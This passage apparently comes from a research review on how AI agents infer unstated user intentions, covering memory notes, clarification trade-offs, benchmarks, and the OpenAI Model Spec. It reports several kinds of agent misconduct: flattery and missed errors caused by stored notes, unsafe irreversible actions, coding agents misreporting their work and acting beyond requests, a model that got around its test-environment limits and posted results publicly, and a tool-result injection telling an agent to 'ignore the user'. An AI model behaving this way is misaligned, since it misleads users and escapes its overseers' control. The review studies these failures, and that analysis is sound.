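| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% / 17% / 54% | 12% / 9% / 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% / 11% / 39% | 3% / 1% / 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% / 16% / 16% | 5% / 1% / 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% / 2% / 5% | 0% / 0% / 5% |

Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the five, was by far the least affected here, although its rate of hidden defects was low partly because a safety filter ended many of the sessions early. It did worse in a third experiment, on feedback. Users who had suffered from careless praise asked for strict criticism, and the agents recorded this request in their notes. With those notes, Fable 5 claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, and Sonnet 5 in 65%. Without them, no model did so more than 4% of the time.

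Requests for kindness had the opposite effect. One user who had just failed an exam asked Opus 4.7 for comfort and nothing else. The model wrote ten notes after requests like this. When it was later given a user's solution to a probability problem that simplified 66/1326 to 12/221 instead of 11/221, it missed the error with nine of the ten notes, compared with two of ten runs without a note. Like GPT-4o after the April update, it told people what they seemed to want to hear, but here the cause was a considerate interpretation of a single conversation.

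Liang and colleagues designed these situations to provoke the failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens to real users. The experiments show that a model can understand a request and still misjudge where it applies. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer made a similar mistake when it inferred norms that nobody in the orchard had.

### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Having agents write narrower notes barely helped. Notes that a judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but its notes still raised its rate of hidden defects from 36% to 96%. Checking the text of an agent's notes is therefore not enough to show that they are safe.

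Storing the transcript instead of a note helped more. It nearly eliminated the extra hidden defects in every model except Sonnet 4.6 and reduced unsafe actions in most models. It helped much less when the agent had to work through a batch of decisions that someone had supposedly reviewed. In those tasks, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time, whether it had the transcript or the note.

A general warning in the prompt isn't enough either. In the high-stakes tasks, every agent had an instruction to be careful with risky or irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted. This warning may have prevented some harm, but the experiment had no version without it for comparison.

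There are fewer tests of methods that retrain the model. Wang and colleagues checked whether DRIFT made a model more toxic or easier to trick into harmful answers, and found almost no change. Neither check would detect flattery. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt used when the model rescores its reply, so that it could discount a user's bad advice, but they don't test this.

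According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, and some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in a trial had responded well. The trial had the same weakness as the training signal, because both relied on what people liked at the time. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update* lists the changes OpenAI announced afterwards, including an extra "alpha" testing phase and a policy that problems with a model's behaviour can block its release.

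Liang and colleagues propose that the software around an agent should store each memory with its scope and ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They haven't tested this, but in the payment example, one question about the account would have been enough.

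## Deciding whether to act, ask or keep to the literal words

After interpreting a remark, an agent often still has only a best guess at what the user wants. It can act on that guess, ask a clarification question, or do only what the words literally call for. The guess may be wrong, a question takes up the user's time, and a literal reply may miss the request, as when a guest says they are cold and the agent leaves the window open. A builder can choose between these options by estimating how much trouble each would cause the user on average.

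### When a question is worth its cost

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) study this choice in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, using a block-building game called Build What I Mean. A speaker describes a structure, and the model replies with the position and colour of each block. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number. For example, the speaker asks for a red stack of three blocks and then a yellow stack beside it, without giving the yellow stack's height. The natural inference is that it should also be three blocks high.

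The model gains 10 points for a correct structure and loses 10 for a wrong one. It can also pay 5 points to ask one question, which gets a correct answer. If the inference is right with probability $p$, then building without asking is worth on average

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

A model that asks first knows what to build, so it ends up with $10 - 5 = 5$ points. Asking is therefore better when

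$$5 > 20p - 10, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.75$$

A model that is 70% sure should ask, even though its guess would usually be right.

The game has two speakers, who each give 20 instructions, 12 of them with something missing. Pragmatic Pia leaves out only what the context supplies, so the natural inference is right all 12 times. With Literal Lisa, it is right only 4 times out of 12. A guess therefore earns 10 points with Pia but loses 3.3 on average with Lisa, while a question leaves the model with 5 points either way. A player who never made building mistakes would score as follows:

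| Strategy | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Ask about every omission | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Ask only Lisa | 200 | 140 | 340 |

The player doesn't know at first which speaker is reliable, but can find out quickly. Suppose it thinks a new speaker is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Its confidence in the first inference is then $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.67$, so it should ask. If the answer matches what it would have guessed, its confidence in the next inference rises to 0.83, and it should stop asking. If the answer doesn't match, the speaker must be Lisa, and it should ask about every omission from then on.

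### What the models did

Bila and colleagues tested three models from 2025. The last column of the table isn't in their paper but follows from their other figures.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |

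GPT-5.1 almost never asked questions. The other two asked often, but about equally with both speakers, so they lost points by asking Pia many questions they could have answered themselves. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but scored lower, because it lost more points by asking questions than it gained from the answers. All three scored far below the maximum of 340 points.

Gemini asked about nearly every omission and still got about six of 40 structures wrong, so an answer didn't guarantee success. If a model builds correctly with probability $q$ after an answer, asking has an expected value of $20q - 15$. Asking is better than guessing only when $p < q - 0.25$, so a question has to raise the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. For a model that is right 85% of the time after an answer, the threshold for $p$ falls from 0.75 to 0.60.

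Users can also give wrong answers. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember users' preferences, mathematically analyzes questions that carry a fixed penalty and sometimes get a wrong answer. An agent that weighs the answer against what it already knew will make no more errors, on average, than one that relies on either alone. An agent with good reason to doubt an answer therefore shouldn't just obey it.

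The models' behaviour is odd because some of their confidence ratings reflected Lisa's unreliability. In a separate experiment without questions, they rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. Their ratings for complete instructions were the same for both speakers. When something was missing, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's were 0.28 points lower and Claude's only 0.1. GPT-5.1's ratings distinguished most clearly between the two speakers, yet it didn't ask Lisa any questions.

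One remedy would be to have the model rate its confidence and let a simple program apply the threshold. The ratings would need correcting first, because GPT-5.1's average rating for Lisa's incomplete instructions was still about 2.75 out of 4, even though the natural inference was right only a third of the time.

Penalizing questions did make the models ask fewer of them, at least somewhat. In a pilot with no penalty, they asked about almost every omission.

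Bila and colleagues contrast the models with people, who asked Lisa more questions than Pia, but the contrast is weaker than it sounds. The 40 people who asked any questions, half of the sample, averaged 7.4 to Lisa and 5.5 to Pia, a gap of about two, while Claude's gap was one. Unlike the models, people lost no points for asking and never got an answer.

### Cheap mistakes and permanent ones

The threshold of 0.75 depends on the game's payoffs. More generally, let $k$ be the cost of a question and $L$ the difference between acting rightly and acting wrongly. If an answer settles the matter, a question pays when

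$$(1-p)\,L > k, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 1 - \frac{k}{L}$$

In the game, $k$ is 5 and $L$ is 20. The other losses in this table are invented, and the question always costs 5.

| What a mistake means | Loss | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| The user fixes it with one word | 5 | Never ask |
| A wrong structure in the game | 20 | 0.75 |
| An hour's work to undo | 100 | 0.95 |
| Files are gone for good | 5,000 | 0.999 |

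An agent that hears "It's cold in here" can also keep to the literal words and do nothing. Suppose that closing the window when nobody wanted it closed costs $a$, and leaving it open when the speaker wanted it closed costs $b$. If the remark is a request with probability $p$, asking beats both alternatives only when

$$\frac{k}{b} < p < 1 - \frac{k}{a}$$

With $k = 5$ and a penalty of 20 for either mistake, the agent should ask when $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, which includes the 0.63 calculated earlier for a guest in a living room. If the penalty for each mistake is 10 or less, the agent should do whatever is more likely to be right without asking, whatever the value of $p$. Closing a window is easy to undo, so a household robot should probably do it without asking.

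Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this kind of calculation into a system called REVOIR. It works in five steps:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. For each question it might ask, the system simulates the user's answers and estimates how good its own reply would be after each one.
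3. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering the question.
4. It estimates the value of acting at once, including any correction the user could make afterwards.
5. It takes the option with the higher value.

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from getting an answer. An answer can reduce uncertainty without having any such value. A robot may not know whether a guest wants the window closed because of the cold or the traffic noise, but if it would close the window either way, the answer has no value. Systems that ask until they are sure of the user's meaning can ask unnecessary questions like this one.

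Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks in which simulated users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. It asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model, and it scored about 6 points higher than a system that always asked.

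The researchers also tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with and without a chance for the user to correct the answer. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell, whereas it rose with every other method they compared. This evidence comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question.

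REVOIR evaluates only one question at a time, so it can miss a series of questions that would be useful together. Its users were also simulated, and real people may tire of questions sooner than the assumed penalty for asking reflects.

If an agent guesses wrong about an irreversible action, it can't undo the mistake. In the payment example from *The Memory Trap*, an agent was about to send roughly $1.2 million to an unfamiliar account. Even at 99% confidence, sending the money without asking would carry an expected loss of about $12,000 and save the user only one question.

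But if an agent asks for confirmation before every risky action, such as deleting a file, people soon approve the requests without reading them or tell the agent to stop asking. It is often better to make mistakes less harmful, for example by moving files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, which lowers $L$ and so reduces the need to ask.

### Requirements the user never mentions

In the block game, the model can detect that a colour or a number is missing. Many real requests look complete but have unstated requirements. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents discover such requirements in simulated tasks based on the iPhone's automation features.

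In one scenario, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague and asks the agent to connect the colleague's AirPods so that each of them can wear one. The literal request only involves pairing and connecting the AirPods. But each listener would then hear only one stereo channel, so the agent should also switch the phone to mono. The sound balance is set far to the right, so the agent should centre it. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to resume it. The request mentions none of this, but the agent can look up all the settings.

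The test has 205 scenarios in four categories: missing context, irreversible harm, privacy and accessibility. Each scenario usually has three to five criteria, and a model must meet all of them to pass. Of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.2-pro passed the most scenarios, 48.3%, followed by GPT-5 with 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 39.5%. The smallest, Gemma 3n, passed 4.9%. Scores are much higher with partial credit, and GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario.

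These scores are weak evidence of how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected scenarios that models had failed. While generating them, a planning model made each one harder until another model failed it or the allowed attempts ran out. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one frontier model scored 70% or less and at least one scored 100%. This selection makes the test better at separating models, but it would produce low scores even if models rarely missed anything in ordinary requests.

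The selection may also have affected the ranking. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter name GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro among the models in this filter, but not GPT-5.2-pro, which ranked first.

In 156 runs where a model met only some of the criteria, agents often acted before checking calendars, connected devices or current settings. Much of the skill therefore lies in checking the situation rather than guessing what people want. One example in the irreversible-harm category is a request to delete old documents to free up space. A reasonable user would expect the agent to spare active projects and files without a backup, and the agent can find out which files those are. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in this category but passed only half of the scenarios.

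Agents in this test can't ask the user anything. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose this because many assistants work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome. This makes some of the right answers debatable. The phone's owner may have moved the sound balance to the right because of poor hearing in one ear, and centring it could make the podcast harder to hear. Asking a short question would be better than guessing whether to change it. The criteria also don't require the agent to restore the setting afterwards.

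### Asking early or searching long

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) lets agents ask the shopper questions. In each of its 662 shopping tasks, the agent must choose one real Amazon product. The shopper's requirements are split among the opening request, a profile that the agent can look up, and answers that the shopper gives only if the agent asks the right question.

Even the opening request can leave requirements implicit. One shopper wants a wireless charger with an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which means micro-USB. Average accuracy across seven models fell from 51.8% on tasks with at most one implicit requirement to 36.1% on tasks with two and 27.2% on tasks with three or more. The total number of requirements had no such effect. But few shoppers would describe a plug that way, so part of the drop may reflect difficulty decoding unusual descriptions rather than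 difficulty understanding customers.

OpenAI's models asked questions early and searched little, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, searched at length and seldom asked.

| Model | Questions per task | Searches per task | Tasks finished | Accuracy | Met requirements that only a question reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 16.8 | 84.6% | 57.1% | 68.6% |
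| GPT-5.4 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 99.4% | 47.0% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.5 | 14.6 | 88.7% | 46.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 97.7% | 39.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 4.6 | 100% | 31.6% | 60.2% |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that Opus met almost as many of the requirements that shoppers revealed only when asked as GPT-5.4 did. Opus hardly ever asked, so it can't have learned most of them from the shopper. More likely, a product that fits everything in the request and the profile usually fits the rest as well. For the wireless charger, these requirements were a USB connection and a rating of at least 3.5 stars, which many chargers would meet anyway, so asking about them would have had little value of information.

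GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the opening request but only 69.8% of those in the profile, although almost all the models read the profile. Du and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble using the information, not finding it, which means that asking more questions wouldn't solve the problem.

The shopper's answers come from a script that responds to keywords such as "rating" or "cable". In a check of 651 sensible questions, 24 failed to trigger the right answer. Asking a question uses one of the agent's 100 steps but carries no other penalty, even if it would annoy the shopper.

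### Looking up the answer to a question nobody asked

An agent can sometimes run a quick check instead of asking the user a question. The main example in *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the question "Where is Lin Wei?" The literal answer is a place, but the person asking may want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk.

Before looking anything up, the AURA system estimates the gap between what a user literally asks and what they probably need, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap sets the maximum number of look-ups, from none for a gap below 0.2 to five for a gap of 0.8 or more. For example, when Lin Wei is in a café in the afternoon, the system estimates a gap of 0.6, which allows three look-ups. It stops after two because it has found that Lin Wei is busy.

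Li and colleagues tested this with 100 questions in a small simulated town. A model scored how well each answer met the unspoken need. AURA scored 0.80, a standard agent that could make the same look-ups scored 0.73, and an agent that took the questions literally scored 0.22. The gain was largest for questions about where someone was, since nothing in their wording suggests a second need.

AURA's advantage depended on worked examples in the prompt. In a smaller test with 25 questions, its lead was 0.16 with examples and 0.035 without them, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Examples unrelated to the test worked about as well as ones taken from it, so they weren't giving away answers. They seem to have shown the model what counts as a large gap. Without them, it estimated smaller gaps, and half as many questions reached the threshold for looking anything up.

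A simpler version did better, scoring 0.83 against 0.80 for the full system. It used the gap score only to limit the number of look-ups, and made them in a fixed order instead of letting the model recommend which ones to make. The gap score was useful for deciding whether to look anything up, but it was a poor guide to how much a look-up would help, since the questions with the largest estimated gaps benefited least.

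The extra material also made AURA's answers nearly twice as long as the standard agent's, and human raters found them less accurate.

The system looks up private facts, including people's moods and unspoken goals. A colleague who asks where Lin Wei is may well like to know that she is in a bad mood, but she might object to an assistant telling them. The literal answer may be better here, even if the agent has guessed the unspoken need correctly.

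### Who does the work of finding out

An agent leaves work for the user when it misses a requirement or asks a needless question. *π-BENCH* (2026) measures separately how well an agent finishes a task and how much the user has to do to get it there. It consists of 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each user has 20 sessions with the agent, and some later tasks depend on details from earlier sessions, such as an agreed way of naming files.

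The tasks contain 524 hidden requirements. For each one, the agent meets it unprompted, asks about it, or leaves the user to bring it up. Proactivity is the share of requirements that the agent meets unprompted or asks about, and completeness is the share of checks that the finished work passes.

| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
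| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

Kimi K2.5 finished its work nearly as well as GPT-5.4, but its users had to supply more than half of the hidden requirements. A test that measured only the final result would have missed most of this difference. The gap between completing the work and anticipating hidden requirements was widest when agents prepared legal matters for handover. On average, they passed 84.1% of the checks but dealt with only 38.1% of the hidden requirements before the user raised them. They could draft the document but left the user to point out missing papers and next steps.

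When the researchers removed earlier sessions from groups of related tasks, proactivity in the final task fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points, while completeness fell by only 2.5. An agent that remembers how a user names files doesn't need to ask again, but recording a preference too broadly can cause the failures described in the previous section.

The proactivity score gives full credit for a question even when the agent could have found the answer in an old file, so it can't distinguish a well-informed assistant from one that asks needless questions. GPT-5.4 also simulated the users and graded much of the work, which may have raised its own score.

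Agents seem to ask too few questions more often than too many. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests. In one, ten models all asked too little, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to invent missing details for a tool call instead of asking for them. The AgentAbstain test pairs cases where an agent should act with similar cases where it shouldn't, so an agent can't do well by always holding back.

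King and Flanigan (2026) found in *Dialogue-SWEBench* that coding agents can solve many more problems when they ask for more information. They took 500 programming problems, replaced each full description with a vague opening request, and had a language model play a user who knew the details. With a standard setup, GPT-5 mini rarely asked for information and solved 34.3% of the problems. When prompted to list the details it needed and ask for the missing ones, it solved 58.8%. A study they cite found that agents in real coding sessions ask for clarification only 1–2% of the time.

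More conversation wasn't always better. The larger GPT-5 exchanged about 12 messages per problem even with the standard setup, but solved only 47.5% of the problems. With the same prompt as GPT-5 mini, it solved 58.0%, slightly fewer than the smaller model. King and Flanigan found that it sometimes asked many unnecessary questions or failed to follow up on a detail that mattered. Their simulated user patiently answered every question, so the results don't account for real programmers who might give up.

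### When the hint comes from somebody else

The agents in these tests do better when they look for clues in files, settings and profiles. But other people may have written some of that text, and it may contain requests. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of an order-tracking tool whose result contains a notice that an order has shipped, followed by an instruction to ignore the user and output "BLUE". The agent should report that the order has shipped and do nothing else. If the user had asked for the word "BLUE", the agent should have given it.

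Reynolds distinguishes authorization (which source is entitled to direct an action) from causal sensitivity (which text changes what the agent does). For example, a web page can influence an agent without having any authority over it.

An agent also should not ignore every instruction in a document. If a user asks it to follow the steps in a manual, those steps have the user's authority for that task. Such authority can be limited to certain actions, so a person who can assign a task might not be allowed to cancel it or change who receives the result.

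Reynolds describes a real case from an OpenAI report in which a long-running model was told to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. Over about an hour, the model found a way around the limits of its test environment, then submitted the results to a public code repository, following an instruction it found there. Reynolds cautions that this incident alone doesn't show how the model understood either instruction.

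The accompanying test is still preliminary, with 18 items that mostly use open commands and harmless words like "BLUE". In one item, the user gives two conflicting colour instructions and then tells the model to follow "the previous instruction". Reynolds originally expected the model to ask which one was meant, but in three runs it chose one without asking. The item is now under review, which is reasonable because many people would take "previous" to mean the more recent instruction.

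Hints may be harder to handle than commands. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email thread in which a supplier has written, "It would be a great help to have the full customer list before Friday." The agent should report this to the user rather than act on it, although the same sentence from the user would be a request. A filter that looks for commands would miss the hint, and an agent that is good at recognising requests in statements is more likely to send the list than one that reads them literally.

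The calculation used for the open window also helps here, as long as the agent keeps track of whose wishes it is estimating. The email is strong evidence that the supplier wants the list, but almost no evidence of whether the user wants to send it. Sending it also can't be undone. The agent can mention the supplier's request in the summary and let the user decide, so it doesn't need to ask.

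## Written rules compared with inference

An agent that finds a supplier's request in an email thread has to infer what its user would want, because nobody has told it how to handle such requests. The user could have settled this in advance with a written rule such as "Never send customer data outside the company." Such a rule removes the guesswork in the cases it covers, but it doesn't help in cases its author didn't foresee, and agents don't always follow it.

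### Why write anything down?

Since 2024, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why. A user who dislikes a reply can look up whether the model made a mistake or did what OpenAI intended, and can then criticise the rule itself. The Model Spec also gives OpenAI's departments a common vocabulary and testers a list of things to measure.

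An inferred norm has none of these advantages unless the agent reports it. An agent might conclude from a few old emails that a team dislikes phone calls, and act on that for months before anybody finds out.

OpenAI accepts in part that a clever enough model won't need rules. In fields like maths, where answers are right or wrong, intelligence can often replace detailed rules. For example, an earlier rule required models to show their working on hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training.

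OpenAI gives two reasons why this doesn't apply to behaviour in general. The first is that people disagree about values, and intelligence alone can't settle which trade-off to make. The second is that a model usually sees only the current conversation and knows little about the user's wider situation. The second reason seems more important for everyday norms. Few people have deep moral disagreements about when to email a client, but a model can't work out a team's habits by reasoning alone if it has never seen them.

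One argument for inference is that nobody can list everything they expect. The podcast listener in *Implicit Intelligence* is unlikely to have thought of writing a rule about stereo balance. Writing a norm down also fixes one version of it, which some people may not share, as with the expected answers in TaarofBench. OpenAI itself doubts that explicit rules can capture everything that matters, especially for agents that work alone for long periods and have to avoid unpleasant surprises.

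### Rules that context can override

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the rewrite retired much of the detailed guidance on style. The rewrite added guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, and a default that models should follow relevant social norms. This default is a written rule, but the model still has to infer most of what it requires.

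The Spec ranks its rules by how easily someone can override them. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, which mostly forbid serious harm. The rest are defaults. Some, like truthfulness, apply until someone explicitly changes them. Context alone can override the others, which are called guidelines. In an example from an earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The request overrides the guideline against swearing, although the user never mentioned swearing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found this ranking essentially unchanged.

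OpenAI decides, rule by rule, how much a model may change its behavior based on an inference. This makes sense because some wrong guesses are easier to notice than others. A user who didn't want swearing will see it at once and can object. If a model wrongly inferred that a user preferred comforting falsehoods, the user might never find out. OpenAI gives a similar reason for requiring an explicit instruction before a model tells such falsehoods, which is that the user can then see that the default has changed.

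The new Spec warns against two extremes in handling intentions that users don't state. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model that only follows instructions literally will fail in cases people didn't anticipate, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. For example, a user who wants to send an angry email might regret it later. The model can point this out and help the user reconsider, but it shouldn't treat the predicted regret as a decision the user has already made.

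Mowshowitz also describes new text on following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is unclear, the model should try to satisfy the plausible readings, ask, or offer a safer alternative. It must not get around a prohibition indirectly or by delegating the forbidden act. For example, an agent that may not delete a file may not have another agent delete it. Inferring the purpose of a rule makes it stricter here, unlike in the pirate example, where context relaxed a rule.

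Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples are too easy, since several considerations point to the same answer. This objection is fair because an example is most useful when a reader who knew only the rule would probably get the answer wrong.

### Explaining the reasons to the model

Anthropic takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority, with which all its other guidance should agree. When it published the current version in January, it stressed in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the text explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, and thinks OpenAI's rewrite may have widened the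 difference.

OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, while Anthropic writes the constitution mainly for Claude and puts precision ahead of accessibility. Someone who wants to know whether a model may swear will probably find a definite answer more easily in a ranked list of rules than in an account of good character, but the account should be more useful for cases that no list covers.

Giving reasons also helps with ordinary rules. Someone who has read only "Don't message clients after six" can't tell whether the rule applies in an emergency. If they also know that clients had complained about trivial evening messages, they can work out that an urgent warning is probably fine. But a reason makes the rule longer and makes it easier for a model to rationalize an exception.

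Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so judging how effective written rules are requires observing how models behave when given them.

### The same requirement, stated and unstated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *What Prompts Don't Say*, testing the same requirements with and without a written instruction. They chose three tasks that developers build applications for: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as reminding travellers about visas or starting with a summary. A requirement qualified if at least one of three annotators thought it important.

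Each prompt stated only 10 of the 20 requirements, and the selection varied between prompts. A short program or a model judge then checked the answers against all 20. The model judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time. The three models were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

On average, leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered accuracy by 22.6%. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as guessing it. How often this happened depended a lot on the kind of requirement:

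| Unstated requirements | Guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| Taken from existing developers' prompts | 65.2% |
| Applying only under certain conditions | 22.9% |

The high figure for format fits OpenAI's decision to retire much of its style guidance, since models already follow much of it by default. Judging by the figure for existing prompts, developers often seem to write down what the model would have done anyway. Models have much more trouble guessing conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather when it matters. Many social norms are also conditional, which is a reason to expect similar trouble with them.

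The guesses were also unstable. A model could meet an unstated requirement under one prompt but fail it under another that differed only in which other requirements it stated. After the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 7.9 percentage points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones.

Updating the model could also undo a correct guess. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. A 2024 update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write answers that readers could skim. A developer who had never written this requirement down might not have thought to test for it.

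Stating every requirement works less well than one might hope, because models follow each one less reliably when a prompt contains many. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, average accuracy per requirement fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. A user may want an answer that meets all 19, and if the failures were independent, GPT-4o would produce one less than 5% of the time.

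Some requirements conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim conflicted with other formatting rules. Models followed other requirements less reliably even without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy at using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3% when the prompt had many other requirements.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried leaving out some requirements. A program tested different combinations on Llama and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy across all 20 requirements, stated or not. This shortened the prompts by more than 40% and raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, where accuracy rose from 83.5% to 92.2%. For travel advice, accuracy hardly changed (80.3% to 81.0%).

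Removing a rule that the model already follows is risky because the next update may change the model's default. The researchers recommend that developers keep testing every requirement they care about, including those they left out of the prompt. Even so, it seems wise to state any requirement that would have serious consequences if missed. One of their examples is that a travel assistant shouldn't suggest dangerous activities. A model may do so only rarely, but a single failure could hurt someone.

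These models are old, and current ones are probably better at both guessing requirements and following long lists. Most of the requirements were also about the content and style of a document, not about how people should treat each other.

The closest comparison for social norms comes from NormGym, which tests arbitrary norms. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its success rate. Although it is much newer than the models Yang and colleagues tested, it gained far more from a written rule than those models did on average. This is probably because training teaches a model what most people want from a summary but not which way customers should queue at a particular café. But NormGym's agents had to remember only one stated norm, so the result doesn't show how well they would follow a long list.

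### What developers complain about

In real work, people give agents many instructions over a long session and leave much unsaid. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. Some sessions took place in a code editor and others on the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

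The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, each with quotations as evidence. A second pass discarded those that the evidence didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

GPT-5.4 then labelled what had gone wrong. An episode could have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

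| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| Took action beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Used a command or tool wrongly | 2.9% |

Agents broke constraints by continuing to ask for confirmation after being asked to stop and by turning a minimal database change into a full migration. Sometimes they followed their usual habits instead of an explicit instruction. For example, one developer asked for minimal code, but the agent added checks for data that was already valid.

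In 44.1% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request and the agent filled it in a plausible but wrong way. For example, one developer who asked for pagination wanted separate pages, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls.

Many of the unrequested actions came from misread requests. Agents sometimes took a question or a request for an explanation as permission to change the code. Someone who asks "Could we store this in a separate table?" may only want to discuss it. Stronger models also read too much into indirect questions in tests, but here the error changes the user's files.

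### Why these shares are not failure rates

The data include only episodes in which a developer visibly objected, so the table can't show whether agents are worse at following rules than at inferring intentions. The researchers didn't count how many constraints developers stated or how many the agents followed. They also couldn't see cases where a developer quietly fixed the code or gave up.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the shares could be. Suppose developers state 1,000 constraints and agents break 4% of them. Broken rules are easy to notice, so developers object to 38 of the 40 breaches. Suppose agents also have to infer 180 unstated intentions and get 25% of them wrong. Developers object to only 27 of these 45 errors, perhaps because they blame their own vague wording for the rest. That makes 38 complaints about broken rules and 27 about wrong inferences, about the same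 ratio as in the study, even though the agents followed 96% of the rules and inferred only 75% of the intentions correctly.

Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, come closer to measuring a failure rate, because they sampled sessions whether or not anyone had complained. They used a model to classify nearly 43,000 records of coding agents working at Meta. The agent didn't follow instructions in 15.95% of them and made changes nobody had requested in 6.62%. These figures are per session, so they don't measure how often an agent breaks any single instruction. The first category also covers more than breaking stated constraints, since it includes missing the user's intent and explaining too much. The figure was 18.69% for sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.19% for those with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

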